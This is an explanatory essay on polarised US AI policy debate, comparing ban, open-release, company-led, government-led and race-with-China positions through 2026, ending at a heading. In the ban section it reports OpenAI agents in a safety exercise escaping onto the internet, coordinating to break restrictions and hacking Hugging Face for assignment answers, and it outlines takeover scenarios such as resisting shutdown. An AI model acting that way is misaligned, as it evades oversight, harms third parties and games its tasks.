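# Public polarisation over AI policy: the ban, release, trust-companies, trust-government and race positions compared

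## What are the five positions, and what does it mean for a debate to polarise?

AI policy covers the laws, public spending and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of the public argument about it, especially in the United States, has been about a few very capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the more capable ones likely to follow. People in that argument tend to favour one of five positions: banning or pausing the most advanced AI, releasing it openly, leaving it to the companies that make it, putting it under government control, or building it faster than a rival country, which in the American debate means China.

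Observers often say the debate is polarising. Political scientists use that word for several different things, and a country can go through one without the others.

### What there is to control

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A company trains the model by running huge quantities of text and other data through specialised chips in a data centre, often for months, and adjusting the numbers until the model's outputs improve. It can then keep the file on its own computers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their main products, or it can publish the file so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it. The second practice is called open weights, and it cannot be reversed.

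Each step gives somebody a way to intervene. Governments can impose export controls, which limit foreigners' ability to buy or access chips or models. In April 2025, the Trump administration put strict controls on Nvidia's H20 chip (Hausenloy, 2025). Data centres need land and electricity, which gives towns and counties a say. The amount of computation used in training can be measured, so lawmakers can base rules on it. One Republican state lawmaker's bill covered only companies using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model (The Next Web, 2026).

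That bill tried to define "frontier model", the usual term for one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The definition changes with the technology, and lawmakers disagree on how to measure whether a model meets it. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets no computing threshold. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A model could easily be "frontier" under only one of the two rules.

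Licensing a model is different from reviewing it before release. Under licensing, a company must get a regulator's approval before it builds or releases a model. In a pre-release review, which may be voluntary or compulsory, the government tests a model before the public gets it. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary review that gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the company shares it with other trusted partners. According to the order's text, the section does not authorise any mandatory licence.

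Preemption is a different kind of policy tool because it determines who makes the rules. A federal law or order preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same matter. In principle, either a strict or a lenient national law could do this.

### The five positions

The ban position holds that nobody should build the most advanced AI, at least for now. Its main target is superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Proposed bans vary widely in length. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that an open letter in March 2023 asked for six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public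 firmly backs building it. Supporters of a ban have to trust that governments can enforce it on one another as well as on companies.

People who favour release want developers to publish the weights of even very capable models. They would rather spread power widely than trust a single company or state with it. They argue that if thousands of firms, universities and amateurs can run and inspect a model, no one can monopolise it, and defenders can use the same capabilities as attackers.

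The trust-companies position leaves managing the risk mainly to the firms that build the models, since they know the systems best and would suffer from a disaster. It relies on self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and enforce their own safety rules, perhaps with a light national law as well. It therefore depends on the judgement of executives who also have products to sell.

Those who trust government want binding rules enforced by a public authority, such as licensing or compulsory testing. A few also want the state to run the most advanced projects itself. Both approaches require competent officials who can keep up with a technology that changes every few months and who won't abuse the power they gain over it.

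Supporters of the race position think the first duty is to stay ahead of China. Donald Trump declined to sign an earlier version of the June 2026 order, telling reporters that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS). This position places its trust in national victory, so it depends on the lead lasting and the winner using it well. Hausenloy distinguishes two strategies within it: "Accelerate America", which removes obstacles at home, and "Obstruct China", which withholds chips, weights and know-how from China. The two strategies conflict over open weights, because anything an American company publishes is also available in China.

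### How far the five can be trusted as a map

The five positions are simplifications, and other writers have divided the debate differently. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counted three groups, whose motives include concern about far-future dangers, present harms from chatbots and deepfakes, revenue and national security. Hausenloy found three factions inside the Trump administration's orbit alone. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists six, including "AI Populists", who care more about who controls the technology than about the technology itself, and "MAGA Populists" on the right. Neither populist group fits neatly into any of the five positions, because Gage sorts people by coalition and motive, while the five positions are defined by what people want done. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the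 American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices where many people see two sides.

A position is different from a camp, which is a group of people and organisations who hold a position and act together on it. A camp can hold more than one position. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Gage adds that its backers think regulation helps China, so the network combines the trust-companies and race positions. Public First, the network on the other side of that election, wants stronger safeguards and has large backing from the AI company Anthropic. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario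 Amodei, has also argued for keeping America's lead over China, including through export controls.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks such mixtures are incoherent. In an August essay for the Internet Governance Project (2026), he describes two stories that have driven AI policy for four years. In one, AI may escape human control, so the world should slow down and act together. In the other, AI is a contest between nations, so America should speed up alone and treat safety rules as obstacles. The policies conflict, and Mueller finds it odd that so many of the big players want to believe both stories. He calls Executive Order 14409 "schizophrenic" for praising light regulation in its first section and setting up model review in its third. He is equally critical of a July 2026 letter from AI company employees that asked for an international effort to pace AI development.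 Such an effort would need China's participation, but Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips.

Mueller identifies a real tension, but not everyone who feels it is being incoherent. A person can consistently want all countries to slow down under an agreement that inspectors could verify, and want their own country to stay ahead until such an agreement exists. Hausenloy describes roughly this view at the far end of the "Obstruct China" group, where America would restrain its own superintelligence work in exchange for a deal.

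Mueller also offers a third story, in which AI is one more part of a global digital economy and markets discipline it as they do other industries. He considers this account "neither polarized nor polarizing", but that seems too generous, because someone who fears losing control of AI, or losing to China, would hear it as a case against their own policy. His essay is most useful as a participant's view of the clash. It also contains a good example of how positions borrow from each other. The July 2026 industry letter defending open weights, a release position, drew on the race position by arguing that openness is vital to American technological leadership.

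### Three meanings of polarisation

Issue polarisation happens when opinions on a policy move towards opposite extremes. Sorting happens when opinions line up with party membership, even if they are no more extreme than before. Fiorina's *The Political Parties Have Sorted* illustrates the difference with an imaginary electorate of 300 people, and a smaller imaginary electorate with opinions on AI can illustrate it too.

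In a hypothetical survey, 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans rate how strongly they favour licensing for frontier models, from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly for). At first, 30 voters answer 3, 40 answer 5 and 30 answer 7, with the same mix in each party. Some years later, the totals for each answer are the same, but every voter at 7 is a Democrat and every voter at 3 is a Republican. The last two rows of the table show what issue polarisation would look like in the same electorate.

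| | Democrats | Republicans | Average of all 100 | Gap between party averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15 at 3, 20 at 5, 15 at 7 | 15 at 3, 20 at 5, 15 at 7 | 5 | 0 |
| After sorting only | 20 at 5, 30 at 7 | 30 at 3, 20 at 5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| After issue polarisation only | 25 at 1, 25 at 9 | 25 at 1, 25 at 9 | 5 | 0 |
| After both | 50 at 9 | 50 at 1 | 5 | 8 |

Comparing only the party averages would show a new divide in the second row, even though no more people firmly support or oppose licensing than before. It would show no divide in the third row, even though people have moved away from the middle.

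The table also doesn't show how the sorting came about. The 15 Democrats at 3 and the 15 Republicans at 7 may have switched parties, or they may have kept their party and changed their minds about licensing to match it. Fiorina reports that the evidence so far points more often to people changing their minds, though one study of abortion found the reverse. The difference matters a great deal for a new subject like AI, because if people adopt their party's views, a party could give its voters an opinion that few of them had before.

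Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other side, apart from any policy difference. The 100 voters could keep every answer in the table and still come to loathe each other. The standard measure asks people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and subtracts the other party's score from their own party's. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that this difference grew from about 23 points in 1978 to about 41 in 2016. It grew because Americans cooled towards the other party, not because they became fonder of their own. The paper also points out that this hostility does not require extreme opinions, and that in some settings it can grow while policy differences shrink.

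### Leaders and voters

Political elites can also polarise without the general public doing so. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) reports that American politicians, judges and media figures have moved apart since the 1970s. Scholars still disagree about whether the public has too, and the longest-running dispute is between the political scientists Alan Abramowitz and Morris Fiorina.

Abramowitz argued in The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013) that between 1972 and 2008 the share of voters who placed themselves at the exact centre of a seven-point ideological scale fell from 35 to 27 percent, while the share at or next to either end rose from 29 to 46 percent. Fiorina answered that the centre was still there and that most of Abramowitz's evidence showed sorting. Part of the disagreement arises because Abramowitz's figures are for people who voted, while Fiorina's claim is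 about the public at large.

Newer work partly supports both Fiorina and Abramowitz. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to divide survey respondents into two groups by their answers alone, ignoring party labels so that sorting could not distort the result. They then measured how far apart the groups were. The University of Cambridge, where most of the team works, says division has grown by 64 percent since 1988, with almost all of the growth after 2008. That seems to fit Fiorina's account better for the 1990s and early 2000s, and Abramowitz's better for the years since. The surveys covered long-standing issues such as abortion and equality, so they cannot show where opinion on AI stands.

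The order of events is less disputed. Fiorina finds that politicians and activists sort first and attentive voters follow. Delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge on abortion before the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two more decades to separate. Even in 2008, more than a third of strong partisans on each side stood closer to the other party's position.

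A fierce dispute among leaders is poor evidence that voters are polarised. It also need not follow party lines. Leading the Future and Public First spent millions against each other in 2026, and Stan notes that each network ran one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

### From the pause letter to the midterms

The White House dates for 2025 follow Hendrix and Lennett (2026), in *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*.

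- **March 2023:** An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- **January 2025:** Trump returns to office and rescinds Biden-era AI rules.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strip a ten-year preemption of state AI laws from a budget bill, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) recounts. The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches.
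- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, aimed at state AI laws.
- **March 2026:** The White House releases the draft national framework that the December order required, on a date that National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) gives as the 20th.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on the 2nd. Ten days later the Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models, and it lifts them on the 30th.
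- **July 2026:** Over 100 companies sign the letter defending open weights. Two days later 1,324 employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that Mueller criticised.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win control of Congress, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports, and voters go against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. How strongly AI affected the congressional results is unclear, in the view of Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*.

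## Why do some people want advanced AI banned or paused?

Most people who want to stop work on the most advanced AI argue that developers cannot yet verify what a system smarter than people would do, that a failure could be permanent, and that competition keeps any developer from stopping alone. Supporters of a stop disagree about how long it should last and who should enforce it.

### The argument

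Engineers train a frontier model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, then test it on a sample of situations. Those tests can't show what the model would do in a situation nobody tried, or once it can tell a test from real use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, focus on this problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted and compare training with natural selection. Selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet it produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners, which supply almost no energy. Similarly, training an AI to behave well could give it aims that match its developer's wishes only under training conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with such aims to kill everyone, because people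 would be in its way.

Supporters of a ban also point to an incident that came to light in July 2026. More than 1,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents were in a safety exercise and hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer could neither predict nor quickly detect what its own systems would do, but weaker evidence that a failure would be permanent, since people found the breach and recovered from it.

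The argument that losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible is mostly theoretical. Regulators usually learn from accidents, as when a bridge collapse leads to new rules for later bridges. A superintelligence that escaped control might copy itself, resist shutdown or disable the people trying to respond, leaving no chance to apply what was learned. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes a December speech in which Sanders compared AI with a toy that injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick. These comparisons understate the argument for a ban, because authorities act on toys and restaurants after somebody is hurt, and the argument is that this would be too late for superintelligence. Someone who expects a long run of smaller, survivable failures first can agree that nobody knows how to verify these systems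 and still think a ban unnecessary.

Much of the evidence about competition comes from company leaders. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. A month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, another release from Sanders's office. A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and somebody else builds the system anyway. Sanders's office accuses Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of doing nothing meaningful to honour their promises to halt development that becomes unsafe. But even a sincere executive may be unable to stop first, so supporters of a ban want an authority that can stop everyone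 at once.

### A pause, a prohibition and a treaty

The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause and asked governments to "institute a moratorium" if AI labs refused. More than 1,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading lab paused. Musk now runs his own AI developer, xAI, and said in December 2025 that he would slow AI down if he could. Even if every lab complied, a fixed pause could end before anyone had solved the problem.

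In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* replaced the clock with two conditions. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence to stay in place until both are met:

1. The field has reached "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. The decision to build it has "strong public buy-in".

Under this rule, neither scientists nor voters could lift the prohibition alone. But the statement doesn't specify how to measure either condition or who would judge whether it had been met. A few prominent scientists who disagree might block a consensus for decades, or a government in a hurry might announce that one existed.

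The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called its signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates among them. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among the signatories. The statement's lack of detail probably helped it attract such a broad group, because people who disagree about which government should police AI companies can still agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

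Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a national law is enough, because they believe a superintelligence built in any country would kill people everywhere. They want a treaty that puts advanced chips under international monitoring, with military strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by their colleagues, contains a draft of such a treaty. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using current, safe AI.

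Much of the draft covers verification because the two governments do not trust each other. Verification focuses on chips because training a frontier model takes many of them, running together in buildings that are hard to hide. Member countries would track AI chips, move all but small clusters into declared facilities, and let inspectors check how the chips were being used. Better algorithms could eventually make the same training possible with far fewer chips, so the draft also prohibits research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

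| Proposal | What would stop | Until when | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs refused |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified |
| MIRI draft agreement, November 2025 | Large-scale training and dangerous research | AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risk | A coalition led by the US and China |
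| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026: ban | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | Permanent | A new US department |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026: pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | The department has its staff and its rules | The US government |

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These include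 the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

A separate, temporary pause would apply to advanced systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the Republican state bill described earlier, so it would cover more models. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and issuing minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving the posts empty.

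Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. This is much like the licensing that the trust-government camp favours, except that superintelligence would stay illegal. The department would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and oversee the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

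Under Sanders and Casar's plan, people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors liken the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could be forcibly dissolved, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the plan, calls the "corporate death penalty".

Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrain. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said people "shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, shares the worry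 but was not won over by the bill. He praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, then asked for "a more measured approach".

Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders tried to revive it on 2 December with the Senate speech in which he made his toy and restaurant comparisons. He declared AI a national emergency, which has no legal effect because only the president can formally declare one. He argued that voters had shown their discontent with AI in the midterms, and he cited Hinton, Bengio and several company leaders on the danger of losing control. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, treats the speech as the start of a political strategy for 2028.

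Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats take over both chambers. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Sanders is also due to chair the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, where he can hold hearings on AI, although the bill went to a different committee. The bill's chances have improved since September but are still poor. It comes from the party's progressive wing, so it may lack a majority even in a Democratic Congress. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could also veto it.

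A narrower bill might do better. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support the bill.

Some British lawmakers are also pressing for a ban. One of them, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, told colleagues that a superintelligence on British soil would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He urged them to "take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. This argument about national sovereignty would appeal to the right as readily as Sanders's attacks on "Big Tech oligarchs" appeal to the left.

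### Whom a ban has to trust

A ban is the only one of the five positions whose supporters trust nobody to build superintelligence. They would stop careful companies, democratic governments and volunteers alike, because they believe that none of them knows how to control it and that good intentions would not make up for this.

A ban relies heavily on whoever enforces it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, that would be a department answering to the president. The current president says that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and wants America to win. Officials in the department would know more than almost anyone about which systems were dangerous and how they worked, which would make them useful to a president who wanted a secret government project.

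Supporters of a treaty try to make it depend on inspection instead of goodwill. American and Chinese officials needn't trust each other if both can count the chips. But someone still has to read the inspectors' reports and act on them, possibly against a nuclear power. A person could therefore accept every step of the argument about AI and still reject a ban because they think no state or coalition could enforce it.

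### Would rivals simply carry on?

An American law would not bind China. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. They expect China to use the time to catch up.

Supporters answer that whoever wins a race to build an AI nobody can control will lose everything along with everyone else. They also want to slow competitors abroad. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development in other countries. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

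The first answer works only for systems that really are beyond control. With systems that can still be controlled, a lead in hacking or weapons design is worth having, and the bill would immediately pause American work on some of them, whether or not China agreed to anything. A treaty is a better answer to this objection than a national pause, but it is much harder to get. Steinhauser wants the treaty first, as an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. How long America could safely wait for one depends on the odds of disaster and the size of its lead, which are discussed in a later section.

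### Can a law define what it bans?

The definition changed within three weeks of the bill's announcement. The sponsors' first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The bill they introduced covers only systems that beat human performance in most of them. Today's best models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so a court could have read the first version as a ban on products with many millions of users.

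The precursor traits raise the same problem. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Yet the sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading labs are developing now.

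That reading of the text seems right. Some supporters would welcome the result, since they want frontier work to stop anyway. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. If he means that, the list of traits needs rewriting.

Lawmakers could avoid much of the difficulty by regulating what goes into a model, such as the number of chips or operations, which officials can count. The bill's pause and the MIRI draft both do this. But the count is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well, though "dangerous research" is no easier to define than superintelligence.

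### Does enforcement concentrate power?

A government can't stop people from building a certain kind of software unless it knows who has the chips and what they do with them. The bill would punish violations with long prison sentences, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a researcher who misjudged what a new model could do might be prosecuted. A treaty that restricted research would go further by giving governments a reason to watch what scientists study and publish.

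Supporters reply that power is already concentrating in a few companies with unelected leaders. They argue that a company in control of a superintelligence would have more power than any regulator. If the company built one it couldn't control, people would have no power left. Supporters also compare AI to nuclear weapons, for which states accept intrusive rules because the alternative is worse. Enforcement might be less intrusive than it sounds if it dealt mainly with large data centres and left ordinary computers alone.

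The strength of this argument depends on how long monitoring could be limited to large data centres. If training a dangerous system came to need only a few hundred chips, inspectors would have to look in many more places, and a permanent ban would commit governments to extending inspections wherever such training became possible. None of the proposals includes a limit on how far inspections could extend. The nuclear comparison is weakest on this point, because enriching uranium still takes a large plant eighty years after the first bomb, while the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling.

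### What does delay cost?

The Statement on Superintelligence itself opens by saying that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". If so, delay would harm people. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 600,000 preventable deaths, and the poorest people would suffer most from the lost income.

Supporters reply that most of those benefits don't require superintelligence. The MIRI draft would preserve access to current AI, and the Future of Life Institute's statement calls for prohibiting only superintelligence, which leaves developers free to build better tools for medicine or science. This reply is much weaker for the Sanders–Casar pause, because a model trained with more than 10^25 operations might find a new drug, and the bill would hold it back until a new department had been set up and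 staffed.

The other reply is that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. In December, Sanders granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". Nobody can apply that rule to every imagined disaster, because almost any new technology could lead to one. It is reasonable for AI if the chance of catastrophe is more than tiny and a pause would lower it. A pause that only moved the work to a less careful country would lead to the 600,000 deaths and leave everyone in at least as much danger as before.

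## Why do others want AI models released openly?

People who want AI models released openly fear the power someone would need to enforce a ban at least as much as they fear AI.

### What publishing the weights allows

When someone uses ChatGPT, the model runs on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware without asking for permission. A hospital could use one on patient records without sending them to another company.

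Users can also alter the model, usually by fine-tuning it. This means training it further on new examples, perhaps to improve its Thai or teach it a company's paperwork. Researchers can examine the weights and study how the model arrives at an answer. But most developers keep the training data private. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that without this data, outsiders struggle to trace a bias to its source or to check whether a model was trained on the questions in a test.

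A developer can't take back a model it has released openly. It can ask websites to stop hosting the file, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on, and the developer can't see how they use them. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can fix it or switch it off, but the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people move to it.

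### The case for openness

The developer of a closed model decides what the model will do for all of its users. Supporters of release think that is too much power for one company, and they don't want governments to have it either. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. The Internet Governance Project recounts that when the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. People running a downloaded model would have kept their access.

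Publishing a model's weights spreads the power to use and adapt AI more than the power to build it. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models cost about $6 million. Frontier models now cost far more, so most users of open models still depend on a few rich developers choosing to publish them.

Open weights also help smaller firms compete. A start-up can build on a published model instead of paying a frontier developer for every request, and no supplier can withdraw the model later. If businesses use many different models, a flaw in one is less likely to affect them all.

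Scientists need access that closed products rarely give. Some safety research requires a model's weights. Companies also retire old models, so researchers can't repeat earlier experiments, and their safety filters can interfere with legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave in groups with abusive members.

Supporters of open release expect that the more people can examine a model, the more faults they will find, as happens with open-source software. The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer who finds a bug in open-source code can usually correct the faulty lines, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to do the same.

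Open release can also serve national interests, because a country's technology spreads when people abroad build products on its models. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that Chinese open-weight models are gaining users overseas, which worries US officials. Other governments see openness as a way to depend less on foreign companies, and the European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its obligations.

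### How much harm does a release add?

In October 2023, researchers at MIT published a study of whether open language models could help someone create a pandemic. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says their main recommendation was in effect to ban open models. Kapoor and colleagues answered that much of what such models could tell an attacker was already on the internet. They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines or other tools.

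Their test has six steps. The table applies it to hackers who use AI to find flaws in software, with the answers the paper gave in early 2024.

| Step | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state could use AI to search software for flaws |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools that search automatically, and they need only one flaw |
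| Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, pay outsiders who report flaws, and protect systems in layers |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model |
| Ease of defending against it | AI helps defenders too, and they have better access to their own systems |
| Assumptions | Defenders will keep getting the best tools and will invest in using them |

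Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier for amateurs to produce and nobody had a good way to stop them. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

The answer on hacking now needs revising. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, had hacking abilities similar to those of a closed Anthropic model from February. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July, was stronger still, though well behind the top American models. ThreatCluster's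 *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that it scored 32.2 percent on a test of exploit writing, against an average of 76.2 percent for those models. CAISI ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than their scores suggest.

Attackers who rely on open models are better equipped than they were in 2024. Defenders who can get the best closed models still have better tools than these attackers, but a small hospital or school may have no one on staff to use them.

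The test's result also depends on what the new model is compared with. Once Kimi K3's weights were public, an American company could have published an equally capable model and added very little danger. Yet ten releases could each add little to the one before and together give attackers far more than they started with. The test also doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and Kapoor and colleagues deliberately left out AI takeover, the scenario that most worries supporters of a ban.

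### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 letter

An old American objection to open weights was that China could use them too. By the summer of 2026 the most capable open models were Chinese, and American companies were adopting them because they were cheap. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites an Axios report that Kimi K3 had revived efforts within the Trump administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models.

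Twenty-five companies and other organisations responded on 24 July with the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The letter names no author, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). The original signatories, listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and the French developer Mistral. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

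The letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. They still think a ban would be the wrong response. They argue that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, Constantin (2026) reported that day in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. By 2 August there were 235 signatories. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

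Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, shows that the disagreement was narrower than it looked. He agreed that open weights widen access and help competition, and he opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". But he wanted compulsory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and he doubted that broad access would help defenders more than attackers.

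Compulsory testing could still stop some releases. If an open model failed a test and its developer couldn't fix the problem, a regulator would have to either forbid publication or let a dangerous model out. The blogger TheZvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. That seems right for risks that come from a model's capabilities.

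### The dispute over distillation

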